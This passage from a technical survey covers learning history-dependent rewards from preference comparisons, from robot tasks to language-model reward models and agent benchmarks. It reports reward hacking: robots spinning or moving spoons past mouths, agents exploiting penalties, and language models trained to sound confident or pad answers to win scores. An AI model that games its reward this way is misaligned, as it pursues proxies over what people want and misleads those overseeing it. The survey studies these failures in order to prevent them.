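Jia and colleagues' theorem formally applies to any history-dependent reward if the state is the entire history. But the last state-action pair is then the whole trajectory, and they note that state-action coverage reduces to trajectory coverage.

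The earlier example shows how much the choice of state matters. It uses random ten-step data and a target policy that always produces "kdoooooooo". In each row, the state also includes the step number.

| What the state contains | Least covered pair | C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | any symbol at any step | 3 |
| The three-state machine's state | "done" followed by o at step 3 | 27 |
| The whole prefix | the complete string | 59,049 |

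The state in the first row can't express the reward, and using the state in the last row loses the benefit of the theorem. The machine's state is enough to express the reward and raises C only to 27.

This assumes that the learner knows the machine. The argument can be extended to an unknown machine, although that is not one of their results. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the candidate's error at each step depends only on the environment's state, the two machines' states and the action, so the same proof applies to the combined process. If each machine has three states, each environment state has at most nine combinations of machine states to cover. Searching over a list of candidates adds only the logarithm of the list's length to the bound.

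The part of the result that still holds is therefore useful for rewards with a small hidden state, provided the data include the important combinations. For a reward with no compact summary, one label per trajectory may be exponentially worse than labels on individual steps, as in the lock example.

### Reducing the number of comparisons

**Choosing the pairs.** Comparing random pairs wastes most of the judge's time in key-then-door. Of the 59,049 ten-step strings, 52,905 are worth 1, so 81% of random pairs are ties. A judge who must pick a winner in a tie chooses at random.

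One remedy is to generate N candidates and compare the best with the worst. With ten random strings, these two differ in value 67% of the time, but someone has to find them first. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when trajectories can have many values, a larger N widens the gap within each pair but leaves fewer comparisons that link the trajectories in between. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating candidates is the bottleneck.

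The 2024 algorithm of Zhan and colleagues chooses its trajectory pairs before anyone labels them. It repeatedly looks for two policies whose expected features differ in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. People can then label all the pairs in one batch, and researchers can reuse the same trajectories to learn other rewards. But the features must already describe the relevant history, or the algorithm will not specifically look for trajectories whose histories differ in relevant ways.

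*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from old comparisons and adds new ones. Its learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and transitions. In each round it draws two samples, computes the best policy for each, and collects a comparison of the resulting trajectories. It also models how decisive the original judge was and how well that judge knew the true reward, so it can give reliable old answers more weight. The version analysed in the paper assumes additive features, so for key-then-door the state would have to include the key.

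A ranking of K trajectories yields up to K/2 independent comparisons under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues doubt that people rank this way, because someone ranking several copies of the same two items is unlikely to judge each pair independently.

**Labelling parts of a trajectory.** If a judge can say whether the first few actions are right, the lock example takes ten questions, one per step, instead of 1,023 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies how the number of segments affects learning, from one label per trajectory to one per step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also lets the learner choose where to cut the trajectory.

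Shorter segments have a smaller range of returns, which keeps yes-or-no answers on the steep part of the logistic curve. If a return of 10 is split equally across ten segments, the slope is 0.197 at each segment's return, compared with 0.000045 at the full return. However, the learner needs ten labels instead of one, and for a history-dependent reward it must also carry the hidden state from one segment to the next. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) combines intermediate feedback with such hidden states, including internal states of the person giving the feedback.

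**Preferring small machines.** A learner that doesn't know the number of states can choose the machine with the shortest description that fits the answers. The number of comparisons required then depends on the size of the machine it needs, not the largest one it considers. If the description uses one bit per state to give the number of states, a three-state machine takes about 20 bits and a ten-state machine about 120. About 330 error-free random comparisons are then enough for the first and 1,680 for the second, by the calculation at the start of this section. The guarantee applies only to pairs like those in the data.

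## Reward models that fit the wrong features of a history

With enough comparisons, a reward model can predict preferences between trajectories like those in its training data, but a policy trained on the learned reward soon produces different ones. If the reward model relies on a feature that merely correlated with good behaviour in the data, the agent may pursue that feature instead of the goal. A reward model that takes the history as input could rely on many more such features.

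### Causes, correlates and missing causes

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem with a causal diagram. In the diagram, some features of a trajectory affect the true reward, and the reward and the judge's errors affect the judge's choice. Nuisance features don't affect the reward, but they may correlate with features that do, because the two share a cause or because of how the data was collected. In a second version of the diagram, the reward also depends on features that the model can't observe.

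Causal confusion means treating a correlate as a cause. In language models, the correlate can be the length or style of a response, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes. Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification as the case where the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well, but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward. This can happen without any nuisance feature, for instance when the model combines the right features in the wrong way.

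In key-then-door, reaching a door after getting a key causes a high value. Trajectory length may be a nuisance feature. For a model without memory, having the key is an unobserved cause.

### Accurate predictions and failed policies

Tien and colleagues tested reward learning on three simulated robot tasks: bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 324 trajectories by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert policy. A program compared all 52,326 pairs of trajectories without error, using the true reward. The reward model was a small network that scored each step separately.

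| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than it gave the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 for reaching), so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures.

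The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the spinning arm reached speeds far outside that data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and sometimes behind it. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances to the mouth are equivalent. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth.

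Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these inputs that remained. Removing them didn't help on the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was a real cause that the model used wrongly.

Noisy labels made the policies much worse, but in two of the four kinds of noise tested, the reward model still predicted test comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect labels. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also found a case where adding more comparisons with noisy labels appeared to hurt, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%.

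The effect of labelling errors depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many. Li and colleagues simulated judges that err more on certain kinds of clip. With these judges, the method for filtering out bad labels was not the best of four methods in 94%, 63% and 56% of cases on three locomotion tasks. They also used a small vision-language model as a judge in a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 46% of the pairs, but the resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were between similar images, where a wrong label does little damage.

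### What happens when a cause is missing

In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 0.040. When the reward model could observe the food, the success rate was 0.973. A policy trained on the true reward reached 0.990 even though it couldn't observe the food, so only the reward model needed the information.

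A memoryless model of key-then-door is in the same position. This seems to be a reason to give the model as much of the history as possible, but the scratching task suggests that doing so isn't enough.

The true reward there depends on a previous event. A contact counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the itch, presses no harder than a set limit, and lands more than a minimum distance from the previous contact point. Resting the tool on the itch therefore earns nothing for scratching. The model's inputs included the tool's position and force at the previous step, which Tien and colleagues consider all the information it needed. (If the tool left the skin between contacts, however, the last contact could lie further back, and those inputs wouldn't show where it was.)

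The learned reward still failed to produce scratching. Using more data, larger networks or perfect labels did not fix this, nor did removing irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a "scratched" input, which indicates whether the robot has performed the scratching motion. They suspect that the network relies on a few variables that correlate with reward throughout the trajectory and misses a relation among many variables that each matter only in some contexts.

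Of the study's results, this one bears most closely on history, and it favours a compact summary over raw access to the past. The "scratched" input serves the same purpose as "key held" in a reward machine, but someone has to know to supply it.

### When every good trajectory is short

Adding history to a reward model's input also adds features that merely correlate with success, such as trajectory length. Suppose an episode of key-then-door ends when the agent reaches the door with the key, or after six steps if it never does. If every recorded success took at most four steps, then every successful trajectory in the data is shorter than every failed one.

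Two reward models fit these data. One tracks whether the agent has the key and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the door with it. The other counts steps and gives a reward of 1 at the first step and −1 at the fifth.

| Trajectory | Recorded? | True value | Return, key memory | Return, step counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kd | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| okod | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dokooo | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
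| oooooo | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oo (agent leaves early) | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oookod | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two models assign identical returns to the recorded trajectories, so their preference probabilities and losses are also identical. Neither further comparisons of such trajectories nor a held-out test set from the same source can distinguish the models.

The harm depends on the environment. If only success can end an episode early, an agent trained on the step counter still fetches the key and goes to the door, because that is the only way to get the reward. If the agent can also end the episode by leaving the building, it leaves at once.

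A few exceptions in the data barely change the test accuracy. Suppose 2% of successes come after the fourth step, and an error-free judge compares successes with failures. The counter ranks 98% of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 99%.

Favoring small machines helps in this example. The key memory needs two states, because the episode stops at success, while the counter needs six. But if every success had taken three steps, a one-state machine that gives a reward of −1/3 per step would also fit, and it would be selected because it is smaller. Training a recurrent network doesn't explicitly favor few states, and the network can easily track elapsed time, as Early and colleagues' models did on their Timer task.

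A reward model can also wrongly credit an early event. If every agent that picked up the key went on to the door, a model that gives a reward of 1 for the first key fits all the comparisons. An agent trained on it could pick up the key and stop.

Larger models don't necessarily learn better explanations. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards for two network sizes. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training trajectories (0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller network) but further from it on the trajectories that the trained policies produced (0.707 against 0.598).

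### Evidence from models that read sequences

Few studies directly test whether reward models rely on spurious features of a history. No published experiment appears to train a recurrent reward model on comparisons in which an irrelevant part of the history predicts the label, then change that correlation and measure the resulting policy. The closest evidence comes from models that score videos.

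*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to estimate from video how much of a robot's task is complete. Transformers usually receive a position marker with each frame. Later frames in successful demonstrations are closer to completion, so the model could estimate progress from the markers without using the images. *ReWiND* therefore marks only the first frame. It also creates artificial failures by playing part of a demonstration backwards. If the video rewinds after a robot grasps a cup, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the model is trained to predict that progress falls.

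Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, measured how much such a shortcut matters. Their model reads eight frames and predicts the time left until the task is complete. During training, they sampled frames at irregular intervals and often presented them out of order. They then tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts on 976 unfamiliar trajectories, using a score where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The full model scored 0.704. A version trained without shuffling scored 0.159, and one trained on frames sampled at regular intervals scored 0.207.

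Those effects are large, but the labels in both studies come from timestamps, which tie the target directly to a frame's position. Human comparisons may be less closely tied to position.

Shuffling frames would also be the wrong remedy for key-then-door. Each frame keeps its label when it moves, so the model learns to predict that label without relying on earlier frames. If an image of the agent at the door doesn't show the key, the model has to use the order of events.

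Reward models can also fail in the opposite way, by receiving the order of events but not using it. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models for generated video. One test cut each video into six pieces, rearranged them so that none stayed in place, and checked whether the models scored the original higher. Human raters identified the original in all the pairs they judged. The best reward model scored the original higher in 60.8% of pairs, and six of the nine did no better than chance, counting ties as errors. Giving the models more frames raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

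The usual training data is part of their explanation. In existing preference benchmarks, 74% to 78% of the labels can be predicted just from knowing which two programs generated the videos. A model can therefore do well by recognising a generator's visual style and ignoring order. These models judge generated video, not an agent's behaviour, but the result shows that giving a model a sequence doesn't guarantee that its reward will depend on the order.

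### Penalties, new data and active queries

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to the training data, where the reward model is accurate. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward. The policies got worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. In key-then-door, an agent that follows the step counter soon produces "oo", and a judge can compare it with "oookod". Each answer from a Bradley-Terry judge multiplies or divides the odds between the two models by e, about 2.7. If the models start out equally likely, six or seven answers on average make the right one 20 times as likely as the wrong one.

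Tien and colleagues' results are less encouraging. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new trajectories from the latest policy, then continued training both the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though test accuracy stayed high. The experiment was preliminary, and Christiano and colleagues did find that continuing to collect comparisons helped. But new comparisons help only if they distinguish between the competing explanations and have enough influence on the model during training.

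The learner can also look for informative comparisons among trajectories it already has. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In the recorded trajectories, the agent usually goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success. The ripples show whether the agent moved recently, so calm water is a spurious feature of the history, although the agent observes it directly. In the other tasks, the goal is usually in one place or a key is usually yellow.

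The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's weights and finds its place with a few comparisons. It then infers how that trajectory compares with all the others on the list. For example, if A is preferred to B and B is preferred to C, it infers that A is preferred to C without a direct comparison.

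The table shows average true returns over five runs for three tasks. Each method used the same number of questions. In the first two tasks the misleading feature is the water, and in the third it is the goal's usual position.

| Task | Random comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Crossing lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Crossing lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |

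The gains on two other tasks, fetching a key and going to a door, were small and could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with random comparisons (p = 0.082), which is weak evidence for a moderate improvement. Two other active-learning methods were often indistinguishable from random comparisons, so choosing questions actively is not enough by itself to improve results.

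More random data also helped, but random comparisons matched IMPEC's consistency only with 1,500 questions, five times IMPEC's 300. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it, because one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many wrong inferred comparisons.

### Asking for reasons

A judge can also say what caused a preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, used simulated tasks in which a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in the picking task was always red. A standard reward model predicted 98% of preferences correctly with these colours, but only 54% after the researchers swapped them. When the model saw images, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83% to 17%, which means it was mostly choosing by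 colour.

Their method adds a sentence, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison. A language model turns the sentence into a vector. The method then splits each trajectory's representation into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it. One version trains the part along the vector to explain the preference, and the perpendicular part to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards.

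When also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, this version predicted 82% of the colour-swapped preferences for picking, compared with 60% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so the results don't show how well the method works with vague or mistaken explanations.

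Hwang and colleagues represent each step separately and add up the results, so their model can't represent the order of events. A reason such as "it got the key first" would help only if a recurrent network or similar model replaced this sum.

### Constructed pairs and handmade probes

Researchers can remove some correlates when they build the dataset. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained a robot reward model on comparisons of videos and gave every video exactly eight frames, so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality. Similarly, if every key-then-door episode continues to step six, even after a success, the step counter gives them all a return of 0 and no longer fits the preferences.

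When the two histories in a pair have the same content in a different order, such as "okodo" and "odoko" from earlier, a reward model can't use length and several other correlates to tell them apart. In *IsoVRBench*, two reward models trained on constructed pairs that included rearranged videos recognised the original order in 84.9% and 89.5% of cases on unfamiliar prompts. The training and test videos used the same kind of rearrangement, so the gain may not carry over to other questions about order.

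These pairs need no human labels, because a scrambled video is almost always worse. Reordering the events in a task doesn't always lower its reward. Liang and colleagues automatically prefer a forward demonstration to its reverse, which gives the right answer for "kd" and "dk" but would wrongly prefer "dkod" to "dokd", when both are worth 1. For tasks like this, a judge or a known rule has to label the rearranged pairs.

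Researchers can also test a finished reward model on handmade trajectories before training a policy on it. Early and colleagues did this by making an agent wait in the treasure zone without the key. In the example above, the recorded data contain only short successes and long failures, so testing the model on a short failure, "oo", and a long success, "oookod", would reveal the step counter. The probe "odokodo", where the agent visits the door both before and after getting the key, would reveal a model that only checks whether the key came before the first door. Each probe tests for a wrong rule that someone has thought of, and a recurrent network may have learned a different one.

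## Reward models that score whole responses in language-model training

Developers of language models routinely use history-dependent rewards, though they rarely call them that. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To train it on preferences, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better one, and fit a reward model that gives each whole response one score.

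### One score at the end

In the usual design, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the reward model starts from an existing transformer language model. It reads the prompt x followed by the response y, and computes a vector for each token from that token and all the text before it. A small added layer turns the last token's vector into a number, r(x, y). Developers fit the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, using r(x, y) in place of the return, and normally go through the comparisons only once because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

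This is close to the whole-trajectory LSTM of Early and colleagues, with a transformer in place of the LSTM. It has the same weakness, which is that training gives no meaning to the scores at earlier tokens.

The policy, which is the language model in training, then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty measures how differently the policy and π_ref distribute probability over responses, and β sets its weight. Without it, the policy would soon produce text unlike anything in the comparisons, and the reward model's scores for such text are unreliable.

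Some reward models give more than one number per response. As Lambert explains, an outcome reward model estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Both need labels for correctness, so they are better suited to mathematics than to tone or helpfulness.

### One action or many

Researchers describe this training in two ways. In the bandit view, the prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after it, so there is no history for the reward to depend on.

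The token view treats each token as an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, called the prefix. Writing a token appends it to the prefix, so the transitions are deterministic. The reward model gives r(x, y) to the last token and zero to every other token, while the penalty applies at every token. The discount factor is normally 1, so a long response doesn't lose value because its score comes at the end.

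Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard practice mixes the two views. Developers fit the reward as in a bandit problem, but the usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates values and makes updates token by token.

Whether the reward depends on history then depends on what counts as the state. "The drug is safe, not dangerous" and "The drug is dangerous, not safe" contain the same words, so a sum of single-word scores is the same for both, just as it is for "kd" and "dk". A model that scores the whole response can score them differently. Its reward is history-dependent if the state is a single token, but Markovian if the state is the prefix, because the prefix contains the whole history.

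Using the whole text so far as the state lets the reward depend on anything in the history, but it gives up the small summary that made reward machines easy to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prefixes of ten tokens. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022) on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and even a million comparisons would cover at most two million responses. Practically everything the policy writes is therefore new to the reward model, so the quality of its scores depends on how well the network generalises. The network has to give similar vectors to texts that deserve similar scores, and no theorem about small hidden states guarantees that it will.

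### Token rewards implied by a trained policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the policy that maximises the score minus the penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

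The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO replaces the reward in the loss with the first term and trains the policy directly.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term:

ρₜ = β ln(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)),

where sₜ is the prefix before token t. A token has a positive implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference policy.

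Rafailov and colleagues work out what these terms mean for an optimal policy. Let V*(s) be the highest expected future reward from prefix s, after subtracting the penalty. Then

ρₜ = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ).

This is potential shaping with V* as the potential. Since V* is zero when the response ends, the terms add up to the response's return minus V* of the prompt. They therefore recover the difference in return between any two responses to the same prompt and lead to the same optimal policy as the original reward. They don't recover how the original reward was spread over the tokens, which comparisons of full responses don't determine either.

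DPO divides a response's reward among its tokens in one particular way, and the key-then-door example shows where that division comes from. Suppose each response has two tokens, each k, d or o, and "kd" is worth 1 while every other string is worth 0. β is 1, and the reference policy chooses its first token at random. If it writes d after k with probability p, then V* after "k" is ln(pe + 1 − p). The table gives the implied rewards for two values of p.

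| p | Reward for k | Reward for d after k | Total for "kd" | Total for any other string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.825 | −0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.519 | 0.065 | 0.584 | −0.416 |

In both rows "kd" beats the other strings by exactly 1, as the judge's answers require. The judge is the same in both, but most of the credit goes to the door in the first row and nearly all of it goes to the key in the second, because there a reference policy that has the key will almost certainly go on to the door. Implied token rewards mix what people prefer with what the reference policy was likely to write next, so it is risky to use them to infer which tokens people liked.

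The token-level rewards implied by a model trained with DPO can help locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer of 38,000 and changed the salary to 250,000 and the position to a management one. The implied rewards changed mainly at the tokens with the two errors. Rafailov and colleagues give only a few more examples, in an appendix, and call for larger studies.

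Two later papers found practical weaknesses in implicit rewards. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit reward models and ordinary ones, which have a score layer, from the same six language models on the same data. The ordinary models ranked responses more accurately when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of responses like those seen in training. On new subjects, mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

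They explain that a score layer works on the vectors, which tend to be close for texts with similar meanings, while an implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the implied reward of one sentence can therefore leave that of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. On the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once, the implicit model identified correct routes 99.3% of the time but never wrote one.

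The other weakness is that comparisons of full responses constrain only total rewards, so a good and a bad response may have nearly equal implied rewards for their first twenty tokens. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that this matters because an early mistake affects everything the model writes afterwards. They cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keep the original label. When they completed the shortened responses and scored the results with another reward model, the original ranking held in 91% to 98% of cases.

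With DPO, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model's win rate, corrected for response length, from 12.9% to 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed opponent. The gain may not come only from better beginnings, because equal lengths also prevent the policy from fitting the labels by length. With a stronger starting model, the corrected win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% as responses became about a fifth shorter.

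### Spreading the score over tokens

If a 500-token response receives a reward only at its last token, the training algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to that reward. Several methods give rewards earlier in the response.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) first trains a policy with DPO and then uses its implied token rewards to train another policy with PPO. It adds a small reward model's score for the whole response, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. The table compares this method with ordinary PPO and three variants, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The results are win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

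| Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO: response score at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Implied rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| The same rewards, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| The same rewards, all paid at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Implied rewards at every token, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the last row, subtracting the sum makes each response's total equal its response score, so the implied rewards change only the timing of the reward. Performance stays about the same as with the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from timing. Zhong and colleagues also report that their method matched PPO with an eighth of the data.

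They support the approach with a theorem much like the earlier combination-lock example: finding the best response can take far fewer attempts with a reward for each token than with one score per response. But the theorem assumes that somebody supplies correct token rewards, and the method computes them from the same comparisons of whole responses. The method can therefore make the existing information about people's preferences easier for PPO to use, but it cannot add any.

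In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide an ordinary reward model's score for a response among its tokens. They hide different sets of tokens, record how the score changes, and estimate each token's contribution with a standard technique, either SHAP or LIME. Their baseline, an earlier method, divides the score according to the reward model's attention to each token. They also use many short training runs to search for the best mixture of these signals.

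On a dataset of helpful dialogues, all nine mixtures used to spread the score had higher win rates (51.0% to 57.6%) than leaving it at the end (48.7%). On UltraFeedback, a broader dataset, the best mixture reached 64.8%, compared with 57.6% for leaving the score at the end, but four of the nine did worse than that baseline, one by more than six percentage points. A mixture that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and finding a good one takes extra training runs.

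There is a reasonable case for leaving the score at the end. The comparisons determine only that score, and if errors in the token rewards change the total, dividing it among tokens can introduce a new goal. The policy also starts from a language model that already writes sensible text, so it needs less guidance than a robot moving at random. Zhong and colleagues cite two papers which argue that the real problem is PPO. Because transitions are deterministic and each response gets one score, simpler algorithms that treat the response as a unit can do better. The gains in the table above are measured against PPO, so they don't refute that argument.

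### Length, tone and other surface features

A transformer that reads the whole response can use any property of it, including its length. Length is partly informative, since longer answers often contain more, but it becomes a problem when the policy can add words more easily than substance. Rafailov and colleagues saw this when they searched for text with a high implied reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step of the search raised win rates by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse.

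In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

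None of the five reward models reliably preferred the correct answer regardless of length. The oldest often picked the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models erred in the other direction, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected.

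Adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of a correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, all five models gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. A policy trained on such a score learns to sound certain whether or not it is right. Fein and colleagues also found that the models give higher scores to responses in the style of particular language models.

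Their correction works inside a finished reward model. They average the last-token vectors of many padded answers and of many concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length one. Before the score layer sees a vector h, they replace it with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes everything that lies along p. This reduced the effects of length, hedging and answer position without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for flattery or for the style of particular models, which apparently don't correspond to a single direction.

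Other corrections change the training. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews earlier ones, such as balancing the lengths in the data, subtracting a penalty, or training separate outputs for quality and length and discarding the length output. Most handle only one feature, which someone must identify in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends the list to five measurable features of style: length, paragraph breaks, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold text. The problem also affects models that score individual reasoning steps. For these, *CoLD* (2025) combines a length penalty with a small network that learns to predict the part of the score due to wordy style.

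Causal methods try to avoid listing every feature the reward model should ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to identify the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy. It then generates pairs of responses that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs labeled "equal" that differ only in other ways. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4% on average, and by 13.2% on its safety questions. The ties show which differences should not affect the reward, just as ties in automaton learning show which histories can share a state.

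Two methods from 2026 separate the network's representation into parts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* keeps one part for the features that cause preferences and another for the rest, and reports that scores became much less sensitive to length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* tests its model on rewritten responses. The model was insensitive to shortening but more sensitive than the baselines to a change of topic. The shortening test is stronger than a correlation across responses, because the content stays the same while the length changes.

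However, a reward model can pass all these tests and still train a worse policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on the score r(x, y) − λn/100, where n is the number of tokens and λ is the size of the length penalty. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

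Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a long answer, 1.5 for a confident tone and 1 for checking a fact, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy allows only one of these changes. The policy then writes long answers. If a developer removes the 2 points for length, the policy switches to a confident tone and still doesn't check the fact.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real improvement from such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The difference appears in the newly trained policy's responses, which the test set doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues also review 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and find that none reports enough to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting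 policies, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and flattery.

This parallels Tien and colleagues' finding with robots that accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of the resulting policy's performance. It also limits what the causal methods can guarantee, because preference data alone don't fully determine which features cause a preference. Each method therefore needs that information from another source, such as a language model's list of qualities.

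### Judging the trajectories of agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, read the results and continue for many turns. The reward model must then score a trajectory of messages, tool calls and outputs, in which an action's value often depends on earlier ones. For example, "I've checked, and the flight is on time" is a good message only if the agent has looked up the flight, so the lookup plays the role of the key in the key-then-door example.

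Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test reward models on such trajectories. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two trajectories with the same task and tools. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and situations where the tools are useless or missing. Most of the worse trajectories contain real agent mistakes. Others are good trajectories with small edits, such as one that makes the agent ignore a changed requirement. The researchers kept lengths and formats similar so that reward models could not use them to identify the better trajectory.

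A panel of three language models supplied the labels. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed with each other substantially more than expected by chance.

The table shows the accuracy of five of the evaluators. Two are standard reward models that score each trajectory separately. The other three are general language models that read both trajectories and choose one, and they judge each pair twice, once in each order. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The average covers seven categories, four of which are in the table.

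| Evaluator | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Useless or missing tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM 70B (score) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (score) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
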